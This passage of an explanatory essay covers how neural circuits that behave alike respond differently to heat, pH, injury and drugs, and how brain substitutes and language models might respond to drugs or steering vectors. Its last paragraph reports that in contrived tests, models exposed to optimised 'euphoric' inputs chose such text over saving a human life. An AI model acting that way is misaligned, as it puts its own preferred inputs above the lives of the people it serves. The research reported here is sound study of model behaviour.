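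Marder (2018), in an abstract for the *27th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting*, reports that many of the parameters that matter for circuits that produce such rhythms vary two- to six-fold, and concludes that each animal has arrived at its own way of producing a "good enough" pattern. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* (Gorur-Shandilya, Cronin and colleagues, 2022) compared 346 Jonah crabs (*Cancer borealis*) under normal conditions. The order of firing was the same, but the length and timing of the bursts differed more between animals than within one animal. So the crabs' circuits are equivalent only if the tolerance allows one crab's rhythm to be somewhat faster than another's.

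The review *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range?* reports that moderate warming speeds up the rhythm but preserves the relative timing of the bursts. At higher temperatures, individual animals respond differently. In *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013) used a drug to isolate the rhythm's three-neuron pacemaker in 14 Jonah crabs and heated it from 11 to 31°C. Up to 19°C, all the pacemakers sped up, and the spread between them did not grow significantly. By 31°C, three were still speeding up, four had levelled off or slowed, and seven had stopped. Some faded out gradually, others stopped at full strength, and one, held at 35°C, kept switching on and off. Preparations that stop in the heat start again when cooled, so the heat had not simply destroyed them.

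Rinberg and colleagues explained this divergence with a model in which each parameter *r* depends on temperature *T*:

*r*(*T*) = *r*(11°C) × *Q*₁₀^((*T* − 11)/10)

*Q*₁₀ is the factor by which a parameter grows for every 10 degrees of warming. A parameter with a *Q*₁₀ of 2 is four times as large at 31°C as at 11°C, while one with a *Q*₁₀ of 1.5 is 2.25 times as large. When every parameter had the same *Q*₁₀, the model sped up with its waveform unchanged and never stopped, much as a drug that halves both components leaves systems A and B equal. When channel opening rates were more sensitive to heat than the other parameters, as in real cells, the model stopped above a critical temperature. Models that behaved very similarly at 11°C behaved differently when heated, and their exact parameters at 11°C determined how they failed. Hidden differences are therefore a good explanation of what the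 14 pacemakers did, though the evidence comes more from the model than from a count of each crab's channels.

Heat also disrupts these rhythms in living animals. Kushinsky, Morozova and Marder (2019, *In vivo effects of temperature on the heart and pyloric rhythms*) attached optical sensors to the shells of Jonah crabs and recorded baseline heart activity in 49 animals and stomach activity in 29 of those. They then warmed the water from 11 towards 32°C over at least an hour and a half. The heart rhythm withstood high temperatures better than the stomach rhythm.

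An animal's past also affects how its neural circuits respond to temperature. Stein, Torres and colleagues (2023), in *Thermal acclimation and habitat-dependent differences in temperature robustness of a crustacean motor circuit*, recorded normal stomach rhythms in two other species, *Hemigrapsus sanguineus* and *Carcinus maenas*, with nine animals of each in the baseline comparison. When they varied the temperature of the ganglia between 0 and 39°C, the way the rhythm broke down in the heat differed substantially between animals. Two months in warmer water raised the temperature at which it broke down, but also made *H. sanguineus* somewhat less resistant to cold.

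Haley, Hampton and Marder (2018), in *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis, respond robustly*, found a similar pattern with acidity. They exposed 15 stomach ganglia and 15 heart ganglia from Jonah crabs to pH levels from 5.5, which is strongly acid for living tissue, to 10.4. All 30 were rhythmic at the normal pH of 7.8, and most stayed rhythmic from 6.1 to 8.8. At 5.5, 14 of the 15 stomach ganglia stopped firing, but only six of the heart ganglia weakened. Strong alkali disrupted the heart ganglia more than the stomach ganglia, although three heart ganglia kept a normal rhythm at every pH. The two types of ganglion have almost the same set of genes for ion channels, so nobody could have predicted this reversal from a list of their parts.

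A careful observer could have guessed some of these outcomes from ordinary behaviour. Haley and colleagues found that stomach neurons with a slow rhythm at normal pH also tended to be slow at extreme pH.

The potassium experiments are harder to explain that way, because they compare each animal with itself. In *Repeated applications of high potassium elicit long-term changes in a motor circuit*, Rue, Alonso and Marder (2022) bathed ganglia from 14 Jonah crabs in saline with 2.5 times the normal potassium for three 20-minute periods, each followed by 20 minutes in normal saline. The pacemaker neurons fell silent in the first bath and took some minutes to start firing again, but they recovered sooner in the second and third. Between baths, they fired as many bursts as at the start, with as many spikes per burst. In six other crabs the change lasted through a three-hour rest, though low potassium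 erased it.

A ganglion before its first bath and the same ganglion afterwards are thus a pair like systems A and B, but from one animal. The woman's own brain may well have changed in similar ways from one month to the next without anyone noticing.

These interventions break the rhythm in different ways. Gorur-Shandilya and colleagues also mapped its failures under extreme pH (six animals), high potassium (20) and changes of temperature (414). In strong alkali, the first sign of trouble was always one neuron weakening or missing its turn, and the circuit never fell completely silent. In acid and in high potassium, the timing became steadily more erratic before the rhythm broke down, but at high temperature it did not. A substitute that matched a ganglion's response to potassium could easily fail to match its response to heat.

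Blocking a single type of channel, as many drugs do, also affects individual crabs differently. *Ih Block Reveals Separation of Timescales in Pyloric Rhythm Response to Temperature* reports substantial variation between animals after caesium blocked the channels for one current. The suggested reason is that some crabs' rhythms rely on that current more than others' do.

### Circuits with a known mechanism

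Experimenters don't choose the mechanism of a natural crab ganglion, and it is hard to measure in full. In *Reciprocally inhibitory circuits operating with distinct mechanisms are differently robust to perturbation and modulation*, Morozova, Newstein and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by building circuits themselves. They used a dynamic clamp, in which a computer continually reads a living neuron's voltage, calculates the current that a particular channel or synapse would pass at that voltage, and injects that current through an electrode. They connected pairs of Jonah crab neurons with computed synapses so that each neuron inhibited the other, and the two then fired in alternating bursts.

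Firing can pass from one neuron to the other in two ways. In a "release" circuit, the active neuron's voltage falls until it no longer inhibits its partner, which then starts firing. In an "escape" circuit, the inhibited neuron recovers while its partner is still active and stops the partner from firing. Morozova and colleagues could switch a pair between the two by changing the voltage at which the computed synapses turned on.

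At some settings, release and escape circuits were statistically indistinguishable in rhythm speed, spikes per burst and several other measures. However, an escape neuron fired for about 20 per cent of each cycle and a release neuron for about 42 per cent. Even with this difference, Morozova and colleagues judged it practically impossible to identify an unknown mechanism from ordinary spiking alone.

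When the experimenters warmed the cells from 10 to 20°C, nine of 15 release circuits lost their rhythm, while escape circuits stayed very steady as long as their two neurons were similarly excitable. Release circuits kept their rhythm over a wide range of strengths of the computed currents, whereas escape circuits needed those strengths to be closely matched. A current of the kind that neuromodulators switch on restored the rhythm in release circuits but did little in escape circuits.

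In the runs where nine release circuits failed, the living neurons warmed up but the computed currents did not change with temperature. When Morozova and colleagues programmed those currents to grow stronger and faster with warming, as natural ones do, both kinds of circuit kept their rhythm. This matters for a half-finished operation like Moravec's, because an artificial part that doesn't respond to a change in its surroundings can disrupt the living cells connected to it, even if it matched well before.

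Every parameter in a computer model can be inspected. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes one set of simulated networks that were selected for similar timing and all fire in the same order. Even so, seven of their 15 parameters span more than 94 per cent of the allowed range. Fournier, Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, made 100 model stomach circuits with similar rhythms but widely different conductances (a conductance measures how easily current flows through a set of channels). They changed the conductances at random, a thousand times for each size of change. Some models tolerated much larger changes than others, but all 100 were more sensitive to changes in the neurons' own channels than in the synapses. This is a difficulty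 for anyone hoping to build an emulation from a wiring diagram, which shows the synapses but gives little information about the channels.

Models also confirm that interventions can work as measurements. Onasch and Gjorgjieva (2020), in *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability in the Balance of Intrinsic and Synaptic Conductances*, generated 7,690 model circuits, each with two neurons firing alternately, and strengthened or weakened one type of channel at a time. They could infer something about the balance of a circuit's conductances from how well it kept its timing, much as a dose of the drug revealed the 4 and the 2 in system A. *Inferring circuit mechanisms from sparse neural recording and global perturbation in grid cells* proposes the same strategy for cells that help an animal keep track of its position. Experimenters would slow all the neurons, or change the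 strength of inhibition everywhere, and see which of the rival models predicts the result.

### The same injury in different sea slugs

The most direct evidence that a hidden difference can determine how an injury affects an animal's behaviour comes from *Tritonia diomedea*, a sea slug that swims away from danger by bending its whole body back and forth several times. Some of the neurons that control this swimming send fibres through a bundle joining two parts of the brain. In *Hidden synaptic differences in a neural circuit underlie differential behavioral susceptibility to a neural injury*, Sakurai, Tamvacakis and Katz (2014) cut this bundle in 11 slugs and gave 11 others a sham operation.

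Before surgery, the two groups swam similarly. Afterwards, one slug with a cut bundle could no longer swim properly, and another made five bends while its sham-operated partner made six. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) rose from 0.21 to 0.64 among the cut animals and hardly changed among the sham-operated ones. When Sakurai and colleagues blocked the same bundle in 34 isolated brains, the number of bursts in the swimming pattern also became much more variable.

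The difference lay in how strongly one neuron, C2, inhibits another, VSI. VSI can start spikes at either end of its long fibre, and the bundle lies between the two ends. At the near end, C2 inhibits VSI strongly in some slugs and weakly in others. Where the inhibition is strong, VSI depends on spikes from the far end, which a cut through the bundle blocks. Where it is weak, VSI can function with spikes from the near end alone. This is close to the arithmetic of systems A and B, with the injury reducing one component to zero. In 26 brains, the strength of the inhibition accounted for about 44 per cent of the variation in how much of the pattern was lost.

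A correlation might have some other cause, so Sakurai and colleagues changed the inhibition directly with a dynamic clamp. In 18 preparations with the bundle intact, extra inhibition made no difference to the number of bursts. In 20 preparations with the bundle blocked, it increased the average loss from about a quarter of the bursts to nearly 60 per cent. Removing inhibition from blocked preparations brought them almost back to normal. However, the hidden difference could have some effect even with the bundle intact. In nine such preparations, removing inhibition lengthened the swimming pattern by about a quarter.

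Together with the crab experiments, this is good evidence that systems that behave the same way can respond differently to perturbation. Nobody in these studies heated, poisoned or cut a chip, so they provide no measurements of silicon. Chips might be more robust than neurons in some conditions and less robust in others. An unusual response to an intervention also doesn't show that a system behaved differently beforehand. The slug that could not swim properly after the intervention had swum as well as the others before it.

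### Is the distinction arbitrary?

Light and sound act on the body's molecules, as drugs do. When light reaches the retina, it changes the shape of a pigment molecule. Sound bends tiny bristles in the inner ear, which pulls ion channels open. Caffeine works by occupying a receptor. Since all of these are physical changes in the body's proteins and pigments, calling light an input and caffeine an intervention can seem arbitrary.

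A thought experiment can separate an ordinary stimulus from a drug. Before the woman's operation, someone records every signal her sensory neurons send to her brain while she watches a film. Later, in a dark room, they replay the same signals into the same nerves. If her brain then does what it did during the film, the light mattered only because of the signals it caused. They also record an evening when she drinks coffee, and replay it on an evening when she has had none. She would taste the coffee and feel the warm cup, but she would probably fall asleep at her usual time, because much of caffeine's effect does not pass through her sensory nerves. Nobody could do this with a whole human brain. The crab experiments come close in one respect, since a ganglion in a dish responds to warm saline without the crab's body around it.

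The outcome of the replay depends on where one draws the boundary. Caffeine in the surrounding fluid is an input to a single neuron, while for a whole person the input is coffee entering the mouth. The distinction therefore has no meaning until someone chooses an interface, but after that the outcome doesn't depend on their judgement.

Learning raises a more serious difficulty, because ordinary stimuli change parameters as well. Hearing a stranger's name once may alter some of the woman's synapses for years. It was therefore too simple to say that sights and sounds change *u* while drugs change *θ*. The parameters need an equation of their own:

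*dθ*/*dt* = *k*(*x*, *θ*, *c*)

The name changes the synapses through *x*, the brain activity it sets off. A substitute that copied both *f* and this rule for changing synapses would learn the name too. Caffeine enters through *c*, so a substitute could copy both rules perfectly for *c* = 0 and still contain nothing that responds to the drug.

Some events fall into both categories. A very loud noise, for example, is heard as a sound and can also damage the ear. The distinction still holds, because the replay would show which effects depended on nerve signals.

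Interventions can be common and natural. According to Haley and colleagues, Jonah crabs foraging near the shore live at temperatures from 3 to 24°C, with swings of up to 10 degrees in a day. Each swing changes the parameters of every neuron in the stomach ganglion. An artificial ganglion that was tuned at 11°C and does not respond to temperature would run too slowly on a warm afternoon, when any healthy crab's ganglion would still work properly. Its builder might reasonably ignore pH 5.5, which a crab is very unlikely to encounter in the sea.

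## Drug responses in brains and in artificial systems

A person may drink coffee every day and have several general anaesthetics in a lifetime, so a brain substitute that has to last for years will be exposed to drugs. Caffeine, the anaesthetic propofol and LSD are good test cases because each acts mainly on a different receptor, and pharmacologists know a fair amount about how these actions change behaviour.

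### From receptor to behaviour

Caffeine keeps people awake by blocking the effects of adenosine. Adenosine binds to A1 receptors, which make many neurons release less neurotransmitter, and to A2A receptors, which help to switch on neurons that promote sleep. Caffeine binds to both types without activating them, and while it occupies a receptor, adenosine cannot bind there. This weakens adenosine's sleep-promoting effect. An ordinary cup of coffee would therefore do very little in a brain with no adenosine.

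Propofol strengthens the effect of GABA, the brain's main inhibitory neurotransmitter. When GABA binds to a GABA-A receptor, a channel opens, chloride ions usually flow in, and the neuron becomes harder to fire. Propofol binds to another part of the same receptor and keeps the channel open for longer, so each inhibitory signal lasts longer. A patient usually stops responding within about a minute of an injection. Electrodes on the scalp then pick up large slow waves and a rhythm of about 10 cycles per second.

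LSD is similar enough to the neurotransmitter serotonin to activate several of its receptors, of which 5-HT2A matters most for hallucinations. *Modeling the hallucinatory effects of classical psychedelics* (Bredenberg, Normandin and colleagues, 2026) notes that blocking this receptor in the cortex largely removes the perceptual effects of psychedelics such as LSD. *Changes in global and thalamic brain connectivity in LSD-induced altered states* (Preller, Burt and colleagues, 2018) attributed LSD's effects on the connections between brain areas to the same receptor. 5-HT2A is found on the upper branches of pyramidal neurons, where signals arrive from higher areas of the cortex, and on some inhibitory cells.

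These molecules have nowhere to bind on a chip. A chip stores the strength of a connection as an electric charge or the state of a switch, sealed off from the body's fluids, and caffeine alters neither. The drugs would still act on the rest of the woman's body. Coffee might speed up her heart, and she might notice that through her sensory nerves. If an anaesthetist gave her propofol before an operation, her blood pressure would fall, but she would go on talking.

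### Dose and effect

Pharmacologists usually relate the concentration of a drug to its effect with the Hill equation:

*E* = *E*ₘₐₓ × *C*ⁿ / (*EC*₅₀ⁿ + *C*ⁿ)

*C* is the drug's concentration, *E* is its effect and *E*ₘₐₓ is the largest effect it can have. *EC*₅₀ is the concentration that produces half of *E*ₘₐₓ, and *n* determines how steeply the effect rises around *EC*₅₀.

Let *E* be the percentage by which caffeine reduces adenosine's binding, so *E*ₘₐₓ is 100. Suppose *EC*₅₀ is 20 micromoles per litre, *n* is 1, and one cup of coffee raises the caffeine concentration to 10. The effect is then 100 × 10/(20 + 10), or 33 per cent. Two cups give 50 per cent and four give 67, so each extra cup adds less. The body takes roughly five hours to clear half a dose. If the woman drank one cup at eight on the evening before her operation, the concentration at one in the morning would be 5 and the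 effect would still be 20 per cent.

A drug with a larger *n* acts more like a switch. With *n* = 4 and the same *EC*₅₀, concentrations of 10, 20 and 40 give effects of 6, 50 and 94 per cent. Anaesthetics are more like this, so a modest increase in dose can take a patient from drowsy to unresponsive.

Even *EC*₅₀ is not a constant, because caffeine has to compete with adenosine for the same receptors:

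*EC*₅₀ = *K* × (1 + *A*)

*K* is the concentration of caffeine that occupies half the receptors when there is no adenosine. *A* is the adenosine concentration, in multiples of the concentration that occupies half the receptors when there is no caffeine. With *K* = 10 and *A* = 1, *EC*₅₀ is 20, as above. If adenosine doubles by late evening, *EC*₅₀ rises to 30, and the same cup reduces adenosine's binding by 25 per cent instead of 33. An engineer who had measured coffee's effect only in the morning would therefore overestimate its effect in the evening.

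### Four ways to respond to a drug

The woman's chips, as her surgeons made them, give *no response*. They work the same way at every dose of every drug. That is correct for drugs that never enter the brain, such as many newer antihistamines, but wrong for the caffeine in coffee, which does enter it.

Her surgeons could add a *scripted response*, in which a sensor detects the drug and triggers stored behaviour. If they know only that a concentration of 10 reduces adenosine's binding by 33 per cent, they might program the chips to scale this effect in proportion to concentration. At a concentration of 20, the chips would act as if the reduction were 67 per cent, when it should be 50. At 40, the reduction would be 133 per cent, which is impossible. A script with the right curve would avoid this error but could still fail on combinations. Theophylline, an asthma medicine, blocks the same receptors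 as caffeine. If each drug is present at its own *EC*₅₀, two separate scripts would each give a 50 per cent reduction, adding up to a complete block. In the brain, the two drugs compete for the receptors, so their concentrations, in multiples of *EC*₅₀, are added before they go into the equation. The result is 2/(1 + 2), or 67 per cent.

*Simulated pharmacology* represents a drug as a change in modelled receptors, and the rest of the model determines how that change affects behaviour. Such a system reproduces the combined effect of two drugs without a rule for the combination, as long as both act only on receptors that the model contains. It can also simulate a new drug once someone has measured its effects on those receptors. But LSD binds to several kinds of serotonin and dopamine receptor, so a model with only 5-HT2A would miss any effects that come from the others.

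Finally, an artificial part can consist of *hardware that reacts to the molecule itself*. The material has its own dose-response curve, so nobody has to program one, but this curve may not resemble the receptor's.

| Response | Untested dose | New drug | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always predicts no change | Always predicts no change | Always predicts no change |
| Scripted | Right if the stored curve is right | Not predicted | Right only if a rule covers it |
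| Simulated pharmacology | Right if the model links concentration to receptors correctly | Predictable from its measured effects on the receptors | Predictable if the model contains all the receptors involved |
| Reactive hardware | Reacts, perhaps along the wrong curve | Right only if the material reacts as the receptor would | Right only if the drugs interact on the material as on the receptor |

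The surgeons could also connect a caffeine sensor to simulated adenosine receptors in each chip. This would probably be the best option for the woman, since it would work for any dose and, if the chips also tracked adenosine, account for the time of day. She would still need a sensor for every drug she might take.

### Simulated anaesthesia

Models of anaesthesia mostly use simulated pharmacology, though with very simple receptors. Whole-brain models are often mean-field models, which describe the average firing rate of large populations of neurons instead of following each cell. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) represents propofol by lengthening the decay time of inhibitory signals. It represents ketamine and xenon, which block the NMDA type of glutamate receptor, by shortening the decay time of excitatory signals. Another parameter controls adaptation,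 in which each spike makes the next one harder to fire. When adaptation is strong enough, the population can no longer sustain steady firing, and changing either decay time shifts the level of adaptation at which this happens.

*A class of mean-field models to bridge molecular to brain scales* (2026) applies this approach to the whole brain, using a model that includes details of receptors and of how different types of neuron fire. Changing either the GABA-A receptors, as propofol, sevoflurane and barbiturates do, or the NMDA receptors, as ketamine does, could switch the model's activity to slow waves across the brain, like those of deep anaesthesia. The modellers changed only the receptors and did not have to write the slow waves into the model, as they would have in a script.

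The network in *Segmentation algorithms and modeling of recurrent bursting events* (2024) reproduces both of propofol's rhythms. One group of excitatory neurons generates the alpha rhythm, at about 10 cycles per second. Another group produces the slow waves by switching between active "Up" states and silent "Down" states. The model represents propofol as a constant current that drives a third, inhibitory group. This current caused switching only when the excitatory neurons had an after-hyperpolarisation, a dip in voltage after firing that makes a cell harder to fire again. Without this dip, the network stayed in the Up state and the alpha rhythm continued unbroken. The drug response therefore depended on a cell property that the drug did not change. An emulation that omitted this property would respond wrongly to propofol even if it modelled GABA-A receptors perfectly.

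Matching average rhythms would not be enough either. *Forecasting Excessive Anesthesia Depth Using EEG α-Spindle Dynamics and Machine Learning* (2025) analysed scalp recordings from groups of children and adults under sevoflurane and propofol. Averaged over the patients, the recordings had a clear peak near 10 cycles per second. But the rhythm came in bursts, some close together and others separated by quiet periods. A model that oscillated steadily at 10 cycles per second could match this peak and still have the wrong timing.

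These models are weakest on dose. *Mechanistic bridges* states that its parameters do not model drug concentration, or how the body takes up and clears a drug. One can make inhibition last twice as long in the model, but the model does not specify how much propofol would do that. That would require adding a curve that relates concentration to decay time, perhaps a Hill equation. Combinations are easier. One can simulate giving propofol and ketamine together by changing both decay times at once, and experimenters could check the resulting prediction. New drugs fall between the two in difficulty, because the model treats any two drugs that lengthen inhibition equally as the same drug.

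### Simulated psychedelics

LSD spreads through the whole brain, but its effect in each region depends partly on how many receptors the region has. Positron emission tomography (PET), which follows a radioactive tracer, can map the density of these receptors. *From neurotransmitters to networks*, a review, describes how Gustavo Deco and colleagues used such a map. They first adjusted a whole-brain model until activity in its regions rose and fell together much as it does in people who have taken a placebo. They then changed each region's gain (how strongly it responds to its inputs) according to its density of 5-HT2A receptors, and compared the result with scans of people on LSD. As a control, they repeated this with maps of three other serotonin receptors and of the serotonin transporter. The 5-HT2A map fitted best, but the 5-HT1A map did nearly as well. The fit alone is therefore fairly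 weak evidence about which receptor is responsible, and the human study by Preller and colleagues provides more direct evidence.

*Transcriptomics-informed large-scale cortical model captures topography of pharmacological neuroimaging effects of LSD* uses maps of gene expression in a model of the left half of the cortex. The model has 180 regions, each with an excitatory and an inhibitory population of neurons. The strengths of the long-range connections come from brain scans averaged over 339 people. The model converts its simulated activity into the blood-oxygen signal that a scanner would record, and reproduces the pattern of LSD's effects across the cortex.

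Both models describe an average brain, whereas a substitute has to match one person. *Restoring oscillatory dynamics in Alzheimer's disease* uses 30 models that each represent a particular individual. It simulates a psychedelic by strengthening the excitatory inputs to one population of pyramidal neurons in every region, in proportion to the region's density of 5-HT2A receptors. However, the density map is an average from other people. If one of the 30 people had unusually many receptors in the visual cortex, that person's model would not reflect this and could predict the wrong response to the drug, for much the same reason that crabs with similar rhythms respond differently to heat.

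All of these models aim to match brain recordings, and none perceives anything that a drug could distort. An earlier project, *A Deep-Dream Virtual Reality Platform for Studying Altered Perceptual Phenomenology*, imitated the look of hallucinations for human viewers without modelling a drug. Its "Hallucination Machine" used an image-recognition network to fill panoramic video with dream-like patterns, and people who watched it in a headset had experiences that resembled those of psilocybin in some respects.

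Bredenberg and colleagues connected the receptor to the image. They trained networks in two alternating phases. In the "wake" phase, a picture drives the network from the bottom up. In the "sleep" phase, the top layer drives it downwards, and the network generates pictures of its own. A number *α* sets the balance, from 0 for fully awake to 1 for fully asleep. Because activating 5-HT2A receptors seems to strengthen top-down inputs to pyramidal neurons and weaken bottom-up ones, they simulated a psychedelic by raising *α* while the network was looking at a picture. If *a* is the bottom-up input to a unit and *b* the top-down input, the unit moves towards:

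*f*(*a*, *b*, *α*) = 0.35 × ln[(1 − *α*)e^(*a*/0.35) + *α*e^(*b*/0.35)]

Suppose one point in the picture is blank (*a* = 0), but the top-down pathway puts a stroke there (*b* = 1). The unit's value is 0.34 at *α* = 0.1 and 0.78 at *α* = 0.5. If instead the stroke is in the picture and the top-down pathway supplies nothing (*a* = 1, *b* = 0), the value at *α* = 0.1 is 0.97. A small dose therefore adds strokes that aren't in the picture but barely fades the real ones.

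In networks trained on handwritten digits, rising doses added strokes to the displayed digit until it became a digit-like shape unrelated to the original. Digit-like shapes also appeared when the picture was all black, much as people on psychedelics see patterns with their eyes closed. Networks trained on small photographs produced only ripples. Much larger networks, which others had already trained on faces, produced increasingly bizarre facial features.

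Bredenberg and colleagues also ran a control in which the "drug" only made every unit noisier. It produced something like television static, so structured hallucinations needed the top-down pathway. But the control also made the neurons' responses more variable and increased the changes in synaptic strength. Experimenters have seen both effects with real psychedelics, but they only weakly support the theory because noise alone can produce them in the model. A better test would be to silence the higher areas of an animal's cortex. Silencing the model's higher layers reduces variability in the lower layers much more under the drug than without it, and has no such effect in the noise control. Nobody had done this experiment in animals when the paper appeared.

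*α* is a crude representation of a drug's effect. It is not calibrated to a dose in micrograms, and the main model uses a single value for the whole network, although every real neuron would have its own. The model represents LSD and psilocybin identically. It also represents some compounds that activate 5-HT2A receptors but mostly do not cause hallucinations in the same way, so it would wrongly predict hallucinations from them.

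### Devices that react to dopamine

Unlike simulated receptors, some artificial synapses respond to real molecules. Many of these are organic electrochemical transistors, strips of conducting plastic whose conductance changes as ions move in and out. The review *Bio‐Plausible Multimodal Learning with Emerging Neuromorphic Devices* describes one by Keene and colleagues with living cells on its input side. The cells release dopamine, which gives up electrons at the device's electrode. This reaction directly changes the conductance that serves as the device's memory, with no program interpreting the signal. When fluid flows past slowly, dopamine collects and the change builds up. Faster flow washes the dopamine away and the conductance recovers, much as a living synapse clears its neurotransmitter after use.

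*A modular organic neuromorphic spiking circuit for retina-inspired sensory coding* puts a similar device into a spiking circuit. Dopamine and serotonin act on it as they would on the synapse between an interneuron and its neighbour, where neuromodulators adjust the firing rate. Drugs and neuromodulators can also weaken signals, which has been harder to build into a device. *Dopamine-Mediated Attenuation of OECT-Based Aqueous Artificial Chemical Synapses* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that works in water, as anything in a brain must, and in which dopamine reduces several kinds of synaptic response.

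A chemical sensor alone does not put a device in this category. *Recent Progress in Artificial Neurons for Neuromodulation* describes an artificial neuron made of an electrochemical sensor, a signal-processing unit and a gel that releases neurotransmitter. The processing unit sets how much is released, so the response is still scripted. Other devices use no chemical signals. In an experiment described in *Organic Transistor‐Based Neuromorphic Electronics and Their Recent Applications*, a plastic component linked two unconnected neurons in a slice of rat brain and passed signals between them electrically. A drug could change both neurons without changing the link between them.

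The dopamine devices would respond to some drugs partly through the same mechanism as natural synapses. Cocaine stops neurons from taking dopamine back up after release, so more of it stays outside the cells. In a half-replaced brain, a dopamine-sensitive device would be exposed to that extra dopamine as a natural synapse would. Cocaine would have no effect on the device once the last dopamine-releasing cell was gone. Many antipsychotic drugs work by blocking dopamine receptors, but Keene's device has no receptor to block. It responds to how readily a molecule gives up electrons, rather than to the molecule's shape and charge as a receptor does. Dopamine would therefore keep changing the device's memory even in a patient whose own receptors were blocked.

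### Drug analogues for language models

The simplest way to "drug" a language model is to tell it that it has taken a drug. *People are paying to get ChatGPT high on ket and coke* (Ross, 2025) reports that a Swedish company, Pharmaicy, sells code-based drugs for chatbots for upwards of $30.

In *LLMs on Drugs*, Doudkin (2025) tested the idea on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini with 100 multiple-choice science questions. One sentence before each question described the model as drugged or sober. The model had to end its response with the letter of its answer, and a missing letter counted as wrong. The last column below, calculated from Doudkin's counts, excludes responses with no letter.

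| Condition | Correct out of 100 | No letter given | Correct when it gave a letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | 45 | 21 | 57% |
| Cannabis | 30 | 38 | 48% |
| Cocaine | 21 | 55 | 47% |
| LSD | 19 | 53 | 40% |
| Alcohol | 10 | 60 | 25% |

If the "drunk" model had been as accurate as the sober one whenever it gave a letter, it would have scored about 23. Missing letters account for roughly 22 of the 35 points it lost, and wrong letters for the other 13. Some of those 13 may reflect which questions it happened to finish. Doudkin found that the model often began reasoning correctly but never gave a letter. The prompts also supplied the symptoms, since the alcohol sentence suggested a loose, conversational manner and the cocaine sentence extreme confidence. The model was following a script found in its prompt and training text.

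*Can LLMs Get High?* compared 3,000 accounts of psychedelic trips written by five models with 1,085 accounts by people. Asking the models for a drug experience raised the average similarity to the human accounts from 0.156 to 0.548, and raised scores on a questionnaire about mystical experience from 0.046 to 0.748. The models varied their wording from drug to drug, but their accounts were about equally mystical for all five drugs. They had learned how people write about each drug better than how the drugs' effects differ. The prompts named doses such as 100 micrograms of LSD, according to Vice's *Researchers Tried to Get AI Chatbots High. The Results Were Predictably Stupid*.

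A model can respond to a dose mentioned in a prompt without imitating anyone. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test in which a user mentions having taken the painkiller Tylenol and only the amount varies. *From Stories to Features* (2026) repeated the test on three small models with doses from 1,000 to 9,000 milligrams, and added ibuprofen and cough syrup. Selected patterns in the models' internal activity grew stronger as the doses rose, before the models began to reply. This is more than a change in writing style, but a nurse who hadn't taken the drug would also become more worried on reading about higher doses.

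Researchers can also change a model's internal activity directly. In *Machinic Psychopharmacology* (2026), Sid Black and Joseph Bloom of the UK government's AI Security Institute gave two open models a set of 40 "steering vectors" that the models could apply to themselves. A steering vector is a list of numbers added to the numbers passing between a network's layers. To make the one for caffeine, they had another language model write roughly 150 stories with a narrator on caffeine. They averaged the test model's internal activity over these stories and subtracted its average over neutral ones.

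Adding such a vector is a full intervention because it bypasses the text, but the vector's content comes from stories, so the response is still scripted. The same method produced vectors for fentanyl, naloxone and drugs that exist only in fiction, such as soma from *Brave New World*. In the body, naloxone reverses a fentanyl overdose by displacing fentanyl from opioid receptors, and it has little effect on someone who has taken no opioids. In the models, the two vectors add. The naloxone vector therefore shifts the activity even without the fentanyl vector, and the two cancel only to the extent that the stories about the drugs gave them opposite directions.

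When UK AISI required the models to use a vector during maths problems, the smaller model's accuracy fell by up to 42 percentage points, while the larger one's hardly changed. The vectors therefore affected the smaller model's ability as well as its style. But the models mostly chose vectors such as "focused" and "creative", so the loss did not resemble a drug's usual effect and may have been general disruption. The models also acted intoxicated when the experimenters had secretly applied no vector, so a slurred or dreamy reply is poor evidence that a vector had any effect.

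Doses of steering produce a curve that looks familiar. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) found that the probability of a concept such as joy appearing in the output follows an S-shape as the strength *α* of the vector grows (this *α* has nothing to do with wake and sleep). In the simplest case, with two possible outputs and constants *b* and *k*, the probability is:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + *kα*))

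The Hill equation with *E*ₘₐₓ = 1 can take the same form:

*E* = 1 / (1 + e^−*n*(ln *C* − ln *EC*₅₀))

The drug's effect is an S-shaped function of the logarithm of the dose, while the steering effect is an S-shaped function of the dose itself. The drug's effect levels off because the drug runs out of free receptors, and the steering effect levels off because a probability cannot exceed 1. The similar shape of the curves is therefore not evidence of a shared mechanism.

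Steering also has no natural unit of dose. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) injected positive and negative states, generally at the strongest dose at which at least 75 per cent of a model's replies remained coherent and their content still shifted in the intended direction. This defines a "full dose" by the point at which the model starts to break down, which is closer to measuring a drug's toxicity than its ordinary effect.

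People can often tell when they are drunk, and experimenters have looked for a similar ability in steered models. UK AISI applied a vector under a meaningless label, switched it off, and asked the model to pick the right description from ten. When given an introductory essay arguing that such self-knowledge is possible, the larger model assigned the correct option 14.3 percentage points more probability than it did when the experimenters also erased the traces of steering from its stored activity, so information about the vector had clearly survived there. But a vector made from stories about alcohol might make the word "alcohol" more likely in any answer, even if the model detects nothing about itself.

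*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) controls for this by applying the same steering while the model judges the emotional tone of a passage someone else wrote. A model's report about its own state counts only if it exceeds the bias found in that task. Under this stricter standard, the models did not report injected pain states. The models in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* did act on injected states, so steering can apparently influence what a model does without leading to a report.

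Another approach is to search for the inputs that affect a model most, instead of using human drugs. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) describes "euphorics", inputs optimised to be as attractive as possible to a model choosing between experiences. The training used only these choices, but the euphorics also made models describe their own state more positively and reply in a more positive tone. In contrived tests, models chose a euphoric text over saving a human life. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) notes that the researchers describe their results as functional pleasure and pain and take no position on whether the models feel anything.

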